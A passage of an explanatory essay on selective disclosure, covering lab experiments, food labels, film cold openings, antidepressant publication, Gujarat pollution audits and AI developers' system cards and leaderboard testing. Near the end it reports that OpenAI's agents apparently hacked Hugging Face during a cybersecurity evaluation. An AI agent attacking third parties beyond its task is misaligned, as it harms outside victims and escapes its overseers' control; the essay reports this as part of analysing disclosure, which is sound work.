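| Rounds | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 16–30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 31–45 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

With feedback, the error had almost disappeared by the last third of the session. Receivers who had just learned that a guess was too high tended to lower the next one. In the last five rounds, senders reported every 3, and receivers guessed 1.43 when the true average was 1.33. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the predicted outcome, although senders still hid a third of their 2s in those rounds.

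General information about senders had no such effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues told everyone in the changing-role sessions how often senders in their session had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. Among those who had received no feedback earlier, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17. A receiver could work out the right guess from these figures, but he had to do so himself. With feedback after a round, he could see directly that he had guessed 2.5 and the number was 1.

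Jin and colleagues infer that voluntary disclosure should work better for products whose faults customers soon notice. For example, customers can tell whether a cereal is crunchy as soon as they eat it, but may never learn how clean a restaurant's kitchen was.

### Two senders competing for one receiver

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, used the same numbers and payoffs with 173 people at the University of Nottingham, over 30 rounds without feedback. Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two, each with her own number, and guessed both numbers before choosing the sender they preferred. The computer then picked the preferred sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%. Only the sender it picked earned anything, and the receiver's pay depended on how accurately he had guessed her number.

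| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2s reported | 25% | 41% |
| Share of 3s reported | 71% | 85% |
| Share of 4s reported | 91% | 98% |
| Average number when senders were silent | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition led senders to disclose more numbers but did not make receivers noticeably more skeptical. The senders who stayed silent now had lower numbers, so the average error after silence grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Receivers still earned more, because they faced silence less often and could usually avoid it by choosing the other sender. They also earned more when Sheth removed the benefit of choosing by giving both senders equal weight, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.054).

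Receivers guessed no lower about a silent sender when the other sender had reported, although Sheth had expected a rival's report to make silence look more suspicious. The pressure on senders to report came instead from receivers' choice between them. When only one sender reported, receivers preferred that sender 97% of the time.

The receivers may have made that choice largely because they were paid for accuracy rather than for getting a high number, which made a proven 2 more attractive than an undisclosed number. A shopper, by contrast, wants quality. If he thinks a silent seller's product is worth 2.2 on average, he will buy it over a proven 2, so competition will reward a seller with a 2 for staying silent.

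The experiment also doesn't test Milgrom and Roberts's courtroom argument, in which opponents can prove the same facts, because neither sender in Nottingham could reveal the other's number.

### Two attributes from one sender

An employer judging an applicant on two skills may see proof of one and nothing about the other. Farina and Leccese (2025) studied this situation in *Hiding a Flaw?* with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the game with one secret number. The other half played with two independent numbers, and the sender could show both, one or neither. The game ran for 50 rounds without feedback.

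In theory, the second number should not increase disclosure, but Farina and Leccese thought it might, because a receiver who saw a number next to a blank would wonder about the blank. Senders showed 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% in the one-number game, while disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. They showed exactly one of their two numbers in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of those rounds the hidden number was no higher than the one shown.

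Farina and Leccese also paid participants for accurate predictions about the other side. Senders expected guesses about a hidden number to average 1.97 if they hid both numbers, but only 1.75 if they hid just one. So they expected receivers to reason as Farina and Leccese had hoped, but receivers did not. Receivers' average guess about a hidden number was 2.58, compared with 2.25 in the one-number game.

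Senders therefore disclosed unfavourable information for fear of skepticism that the receivers didn't have. Without feedback, they couldn't learn that this fear was mistaken. If they had seen the receivers' guesses, they might have started hiding more, or the receivers might have become warier first, but the experiment doesn't show which would have happened.

### Why silence came to mean the worst in an auction

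An older experiment produced results much closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-bid Auctions*, let sellers decide whether to reveal the quality of an asset to buyers who then bid against each other. Jin and colleagues report that both the prices and the quality of the unrevealed items unravelled. According to Sheth, the buyers came to assume the worst during the experiment.

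Learning is one likely reason. Farina and Leccese write that the departures from theory in these auctions faded as subjects learned, much as they did in Jin and colleagues' feedback sessions. Bidders may also have learned to distrust silence from the winner's curse, since whoever overrated an unrevealed item could win it and overpay.

The auction makes the result harder to interpret, however. In a first-price auction, the winner pays what he bid, so bidders have reason to offer less than they think an item is worth. A low bid for an unrevealed item may therefore reflect this incentive as well as skepticism about the seller. Jin and colleagues chose a simple guessing task partly to avoid such complications.

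Auctions don't always protect buyers. Sheth describes an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which sellers chose which pieces of evidence to show. Sellers disclosed more when they had competitors, but buyers didn't adjust their bids for the selective disclosure and ended up no better off.

Senders can also be an obstacle to unravelling. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) ran a labour-market version in which a computer played the receiver, so nobody could profit from a naive employer. Farina and Leccese note that disclosure was still incomplete. Some senders evidently don't work through the unravelling argument, or don't expect others to.

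### Selection from a larger pile

In the experiments with secret numbers, the sender could only tell the truth or stay silent. Farina and colleagues tested what happens when she can also choose which evidence to show. Their 414 participants were students at Columbia University and New York University. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw *N* balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. As in their theoretical example, 45% of the balls in a red urn were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. She could show the receiver up to *K* of the drawn balls. He then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned one point for each percentage point he stated.

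Each participant played 30 rounds of one version, and the results below come from the last 15. The last column compares receivers' answers with the best possible answers given how senders in that version actually behaved.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls she had | Average share of permitted balls shown | Receivers' average overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 |
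| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 |

Senders with no spare balls concealed about a third of what they could have shown, while those with ten or fifty balls to choose from concealed almost nothing and picked the best instead. If an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the average grade of a single ball shown rose from 2.3 with one ball available to 3.6 with ten. Across all versions, 56% of senders followed the theory's strategy exactly in at least 80% of the later rounds.

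Receivers discounted a ball that the sender had selected, but not by enough. When they saw one A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had drawn only that ball, and at 64% if she had chosen it from fifty. The right answer in the second case would have been 50% if every sender had shown her best ball. Some senders were more scrupulous, so it was somewhat higher, but still below 64%.

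Farina and colleagues also compared messages with the same average grade. Receivers lowered their answers by 17 to 28 points when the sender had extra balls to choose from, but they should have lowered them by 26 to 43. Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four comparisons and about four-fifths in the other.

The same receivers overestimated when evidence was concealed, by 10 to 15 points when a sender without spare balls showed nothing and by 5 to 12 points when a sender with spare balls showed as many as she could. When they saw everything the sender had, they were 5 points too high in one version and 3 too low in the other. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. Receivers got an empty message about a third of the time in the version with a single ball, but with fifty balls nearly every message showed a selection of what the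 sender had.

Farina and colleagues show that both errors fit a model that assumes a fixed share of receivers is naive about both missing and selected balls.

These errors persisted even though participants saw the colour of the urn and all the balls that had been available to the sender after every round. Receivers became more skeptical over time in many of the versions, but they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds. The kind of feedback may be the reason. A receiver who guesses 2.5 and then sees a 1 knows how far off he was, but one who says 64% can't tell from a single urn whether he should have said 55%. About half of the urns are red whatever he says, and he would have to keep a tally over many rounds to find out.

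### Senders who avoid deceiving

Some senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues measured informativeness as the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. They calculated it for the theory, for an ideal receiver who responded perfectly to what the senders did, and for the actual receivers. The theoretical figures differ slightly from those given earlier because these use the balls actually drawn in the experiment.

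| Balls shown, out of balls available | Theory | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With fifty balls, senders' messages should have been nearly useless, yet an ideal receiver could have learned quite a lot from them. Much of the difference came from a minority of senders whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. These senders showed their best balls like everyone else when the urn was red, but when it was yellow, they held back the As that would have misled the receiver and often showed their worst balls.

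In the version with three balls out of fifty, they made up 17% of senders and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who stayed close to the theory's strategy. In the version with three balls out of ten, they made up only 9% of senders and gave up more points, averaging 32 a round compared with 60.

Experiments on cheap talk often find that senders are more truthful than theory predicts, which Cai and Wang (2006) attributed to a dislike of lying. But nobody in the urn experiment could lie. A sender who drew three As from a yellow urn could show three genuine As. The deception-averse senders seem to have disliked creating a false impression, even with true evidence. The earlier disclosure experiments could hardly have detected this, because the theory already predicted full disclosure and senders could not disclose more than that.

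Deception-averse senders complicate the case for compulsory disclosure. In the version with one ball, such a sender who draws an A from a yellow urn can withhold it, but a rule requiring disclosure would force her to mislead the receiver. Farina and colleagues simulated this rule. Informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept interpreting messages as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule also led them to interpret each ball correctly on average. The rule would help more in a population with fewer deception-averse senders.

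Actual receivers benefited little from the senders' scruples. With three balls out of fifty, the receivers' answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with the truth, while fully skeptical receivers facing only self-serving senders would have achieved 0.22.

The senders in this experiment knew the colour of the urn, so they could easily see when an A was misleading. A seller who has only her own test results may sincerely believe the most favourable ones.

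### Readers who hope for a particular answer

In the number and urn experiments, receivers earned money for being right and had no reason to prefer one answer to another. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2024) studies receivers whose skepticism may depend on what they would like to believe. For example, an investor who already owns a company's shares might be slower to assume the worst about a missing figure than one who is deciding whether to buy. Farina and colleagues list the paper among experiments in which senders concealed more than the theory predicts.

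Such motives would matter most when a reader is already committed to the sender. A test with secret numbers can't detect them, because nobody cares whether a stranger's number is a 1 or a 4.

### From students to professional readers

The participants were mostly students playing for small sums. Average earnings, including the show-up fee, were $26.60 at Harvard, about £12 in Nottingham, $19 in Maryland and $30.51 in the urn experiment. Even in Jin and colleagues' high-stakes task, a perfect guess earned a receiver only $4.40. The task shows that a few extra dollars don't make people reason better about silence, but not how carefully an analyst would think with her job at risk.

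A professional reader can also ask for the missing figure, compare this year's report with last year's, or refuse to deal again with a firm that hid something. The students in the experiments faced a new anonymous partner each round and could do none of this. Reasoning ability also varies between people. In Sheth's experiment, receivers who correctly answered at least one of three short reasoning questions had beliefs about silent senders that were 0.45 lower on average, and therefore more accurate. If employers select analysts for this ability, students may be a poor guide to how analysts interpret silence.

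Other differences put the professional at a disadvantage. She is rarely as sure as the students were that the sender has evidence, or of how much there is. Excessive trust could therefore be greater outside the laboratory than in it, and Jin and colleagues warn against assuming that their effects would be the same size in real markets.

Experience may not help a regulator much unless she finds out when she was wrong. The students who learned to distrust silence heard the truth within moments of each guess, up to 45 times in a session. A regulator who approves a product may wait years to learn what the manufacturer left out, and if the fault never comes to light, she will go on thinking she judged the product correctly.

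## Evidence from markets, medicine and audits

Jin and colleagues point out that unravelling is hard to test directly in a real market, because a firm's silence may reflect the cost of proof, a lack of evidence or naive customers. When someone else reports on the firm, a conflict of interest may also contribute. But in most markets at least one of these explanations does not apply, and in some studies researchers could see what the silent firms were hiding.

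### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act took effect in the 1990s, American food companies could choose whether to put a nutrition label on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data for salad dressings from before and after the change.

Before the law required nutrition labels, every low-fat dressing had one, but most higher-fat dressings did not. A shopper who saw no label could therefore infer that the dressing wasn't low in fat. Mathios found that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so the shopper couldn't tell how much fat a particular one had. After the law took effect, the highest-fat dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

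Either naive or skeptical shoppers could have caused the lost sales. In the earlier example in which proof costs 0.1, the buyer pays every silent seller 0.1, which is correct on average. If a law made these sellers disclose, the worst seller's price would still fall to zero and the best one's would rise to 0.2. Naive shoppers would have overrated the unlabelled dressings as a group, so the group as a whole should have lost sales, but a fall among only the fattest dressings is consistent with either explanation.

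Manufacturers probably didn't leave labels off out of ignorance, since they know their own recipes. Cost is harder to rule out. Mathios describes disclosure in this market as credible and cheap, but Progressive Grocer's *Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition* reports that changing about 250,000 food labels cost the industry between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 per label. That is trivial for a national brand but perhaps not for a small producer. Some shoppers may also prefer a fattier dressing for its taste, in which case buyers don't agree on what the worst case is.

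### Restaurants that could post a grade

According to Jin and colleagues, most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard. Posting it would cost almost nothing, so neither the cost nor not knowing their grade explains why these restaurants don't post it.

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reports that inspection scores then rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. If diners had already been inferring poor hygiene from a restaurant's silence about its inspections, the cards should have made much less difference. But the study can't distinguish diners who reasoned badly about that silence from diners who had never thought about inspections until they saw a card.

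*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) studied a voluntary restaurant hygiene grading scheme that Maricopa County, Arizona, began in 2011. Only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grade, as the theory predicts. Among restaurants with an A, however, the cleaner ones posted less often than those that had only just earned it.

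Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignalling, in which a sender with excellent evidence stays silent to show that she doesn't need it. This works only if the receiver has other information about her, such as a restaurant's reputation. Senders with the best and worst evidence then both stay silent, so a diner who assumes the worst about every restaurant without a grade will avoid some of the cleanest.

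### Business schools and their rankings

The same pattern appears among business schools. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the home, graduate and MBA pages of 240 American schools in spring 2012 for any mention of a ranking, and compared the results with each school's place in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. The table also covers two lists that don't rank their members, a Princeton Review list of top schools and the list of schools accredited by the AACSB, which accredits about 5% of business schools worldwide.

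| *U.S. News* rank | Displays any ranking | Mentions the Princeton Review list | Mentions AACSB accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 7% | 35% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 9% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 30% | 78% |

Jin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that lower-ranked schools are less likely to display their rankings, but that holds only from about 26th place down. The best schools display theirs least of all, which Luca and Smith think countersignalling explains. In support, they found that business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were less likely to mention a ranking.

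Schools outside the top 25 hid poor rankings and also chose which rankings to publicise. Luca and Smith counted 38 different rankings, and the five publications that rank whole schools disagreed so much that 15 schools could claim a place in at least one top ten. A school that placed poorly in one ranking could look for a better place in another, or mention a list that also included Harvard and Stanford without giving its own position.

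Even among schools that displayed a ranking, 72% left out something useful. A school in 20th place might call itself "top 20", and a school that was top-ranked in the Northeast might leave out the region. Some posted an old ranking without the current one. A fully skeptical applicant would read "top 20" as 20th, so schools would have a reason to be vague only if they expected some applicants to read it more generously.

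Cost and ignorance can't explain much about why a school would omit its ranking, because adding a line to a website costs almost nothing and every school knows its rank. But Luca and Smith observed only the schools, so they can't say how applicants interpreted a missing ranking. Applicants could also look up the rankings themselves, which removes much of the pressure on a school to disclose.

A more recent study, described by Moos (2026) in *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, looked at where applicants who took the GMAT, an admissions test, sent their scores. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), prospective students may not treat a school's absence from a ranking as bad news. But a school can be absent without having withheld anything, since the publication may not have ranked it.

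### Films that critics didn't see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes skip this if they expect bad reviews. The industry calls this a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films and found that those with cold openings earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than their quality and other characteristics would predict.

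The usual innocent explanations, cost and uncertainty about quality, don't explain why studios withhold films from critics. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* notes that a screening for critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also know how good their films are, because they almost always test them on audiences first.

*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), a second paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, covers films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Critics who later saw the cold-opened films scored them 30 out of 100 on average, and none reached 67. If filmgoers had inferred this low quality from the lack of reviews, a cold-opened film would have earned no more than an equally bad film that critics had panned before release.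 Cold-opened films earned $25 million on average, so a 20% premium over such a film would be worth about $4 million.

Two other findings suggest that audiences expected too much. Online raters scored cold-opened films about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films that critics had reviewed, as one would expect if more viewers were disappointed. The premium for cold opening was also smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened later, when American reviews were already available.

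Brown and colleagues explain the premium with a model in which people take only a few steps of the unravelling argument. A filmgoer who takes no steps assumes that a film without reviews is average. One who takes one step realizes that studios would then hide every below-average film, so he expects an unreviewed film to be below average. The number of steps that best fitted filmgoers' behaviour was fairly close to the number found in laboratory games.

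Studios seem at first to have overestimated how suspicious audiences would be of films withheld from critics. They cold-opened about 6% of films in 2000–2005 and 18% in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned from the box office that cold opening raised revenue, while filmgoers learned more slowly. In the earlier period, studios resembled the overcautious senders in Farina and Leccese's experiment, except that the studios could see how audiences responded.

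The evidence for the premium comes mainly from the later years. In 2000–2005, the premium was too small to distinguish from zero. Brown and colleagues also warn that cold opening may not have caused it, because studios choose which films to open cold. These films were more often horror or suspense, for example, and fans of those genres may care less about critics. The comparison adjusts for genre, budget, advertising and stars, and matching each cold-opened film with similar reviewed films gave an even larger premium. But the films could still differ in some unmeasured way, such as having unusually good trailers. If trailers explained the premium, it should have been largest for heavily advertised films, but it was smaller for them.

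Even if the premium is causal, it may arise because filmgoers don't notice that reviews are missing, rather than because they reason badly about silence. Many probably don't know whether critics have seen a film, whereas a receiver in the laboratory could hardly miss that the sender had reported nothing.

### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Doctors who read medical journals can't see unpublished trials, even though they are more expert than filmgoers and have more reason to care about what is missing. A drug company seeking US approval has to give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for a long time it could largely choose which ones to publish.

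Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals.

| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
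| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to favour the drug, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

A skeptical doctor could have discounted the published average if she had known that 74 trials existed. But counting trials wouldn't have exposed the 11 negative trials that were published as positive. To detect those, she would have needed to know what each trial had originally set out to measure.

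The companies had already run these trials and analysed them for the FDA, so ignorance of the results can't explain the gaps, and publishing the trials would have cost little compared with running them. The pattern fits a conflict of interest. But Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them, and they didn't test whether doctors allowed for the missing trials when prescribing.

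### What trial registration changed

From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that hadn't been registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results on a public website.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants. Of the 30 trials in the FDA's files, 15 were negative. Journals had reported seven of those accurately, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. The published record exaggerated the drugs' effects by about half as much as before. Trial registration may partly explain the improvement, but publicity about the earlier concealment could also have made companies and journals more careful.

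Fixing the main outcome in advance seems to matter too. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance. Better standard care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

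Registration lets readers see which trial results are missing, but it works less well if nobody enforces it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in 2020 that of 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov, 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all.

### Auditors chosen by the polluter

Auditors in the western Indian state of Gujarat often seem to have invented evidence. Except in the rewritten drug trials, the senders discussed so far mostly withheld or selected genuine evidence.

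Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to both the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480). A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

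Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the Board. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that came under the private audit rules. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
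- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants didn't know that this might happen. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits.

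| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, then 66% of the readings they reported as compliant really were compliant under the old system, and 92% were under the new one.

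Auditors under the old system put 73% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a result just inside the limit is less likely to attract attention than a very good one.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

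### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because waste water was cleaner, while air pollution hardly changed.

The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This matches the way the Board punished violations. Threats of closure and orders to disconnect a plant's electricity made up fewer than 10% of its actions for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only where the Board would act on them. The size of the reduction also depends on a few plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues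 capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at about $7,300, but describe both figures as tentative.

### Why the old reports were false

The old system failed even though the Board was skeptical of the audits. The Board considered them too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Since it couldn't tell which reports were honest, its skepticism gave plants no reason to pay for honest audits. A plant still had to submit an audit, so it made sense to buy a cheap one.

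The results support the view that auditors misreport when their clients choose and pay them, but the experiment changed too much at once to show that this conflict of interest was the only cause. The new fee covered the cost of the measurements, which the old one often didn't, so some of the false readings may have come from auditors who couldn't afford to take real ones. Re-checks and bonuses could also have improved accuracy even if plants had still chosen their own auditors.

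The study offers some evidence on the separate changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although no comparison group received the other changes without the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after engineers re-checked another of their clients in that system. They doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, because an unmonitored auditor could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. Over a longer period, auditors might have found ways to collude with the engineers.

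The new system didn't make more plants submit an audit. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment sent the Board nothing, though the Board could legally close eligible plants for this. Some had changed products or disputed that the rules applied to them. But pollution fell less among plants that did submit audits, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty plants had avoided submitting them under the old system.

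## What AI developers report about their own models

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which had to hire an outside auditor, AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, choose which results to publish and write the reports themselves. Customers, investors and regulators who read these reports often can't check the evidence or tell what is missing.

### What a system card contains

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes about a new model. It typically gives scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. It also describes the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

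Outsiders can repeat some of these tests. Many developers offer their models through an API, which lets customers' software send questions to the model, so a rival can run a public benchmark and compare the scores. But developers rarely publish their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that companies publish many evaluations but often omit details that others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score may come partly from memorized answers.

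A benchmark score for a public model is close to verifiable evidence, because someone could expose a false one. A reported result from a private test of a version that only the developer's staff can use is closer to cheap talk. Readers can rely on it only if lying would probably hurt the company more than it helped.

Some statements are too vague to check. In its report on Llama 3.1, Meta stated only that it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers can't tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards. A skeptical reader would also assume the largest uplift that Meta could still describe as not meaningful.

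A system card can also disclose an unwelcome fact where few people will see it. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. According to the article, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the standard in its own safety framework.

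### Evidence that readers don't know about

Readers can hold a developer's silence against it only if they know there is something to report, and public promises help them know this. Google and OpenAI had both promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Readers knew that something was missing, but for weeks they couldn't tell whether Google was withholding results or had never tested the model.

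Silence about incidents is harder to interpret, because nobody expects a report on a particular date. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was hacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), in August.

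Until 20 July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, so its silence wasn't a decision to withhold evidence. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it and spoke up. Otherwise, disclosure would have depended on OpenAI discovering the attack and choosing to report it.

OpenAI also learned in August of an incident involving access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Investigations take time, and an early report can be wrong, so the delay doesn't prove concealment. But readers had no reason to suspect an incident during those weeks.

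A month without an incident report can be weak evidence that no incident happened. Suppose a serious incident happens in one month out of five, and the developer notices half of these incidents within the month and reports half of those it notices. After a month with no report, the chance that there was an incident falls only from 20% to 16%. If the developer reported everything it noticed, the chance would fall to 11%. For silence to be more reassuring than that, the developer would have to monitor its agents better.

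### How many versions the developer tried

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested several private versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

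This is the earlier problem of a seller who shows her best result and keeps the number of runs secret. If all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. To see how large the errors were in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

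LMArena, which ran the ranking, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objects to the claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more, because this came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the scores themselves. That objection has force, since Singh and colleagues describe a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects even that to vanish as new users vote on the released model.

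New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's users like best, which LMArena regards as a real improvement. Whether it is an improvement for a particular buyer depends on how closely the buyer's needs match those users' tastes.

Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to developers, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. As in Milgrom and Roberts's courtroom, the dispute brought out facts that one side alone might not have published, including the 27 versions and the 11-point estimate.

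Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Arena sends developers the results and marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct for a score that was high by luck, but readers still don't learn how many versions the developer tested.

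In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many versions a developer could have privately tested before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer that tested one version needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors. If it picked the best of 27 versions with independent errors, it would need about 2.9. But versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 independent versions would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, they count as between 5 and 19 independent tries, so the lead must be between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

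Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had hidden anything. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more versions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, add that the top score in a ranking tends to be too high anyway because of the winner's curse, and they propose a statistical correction. Buyers choosing between neighbours in a ranking should therefore give little weight to the order, whatever they believe about hidden versions.

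### Two scores for the same model

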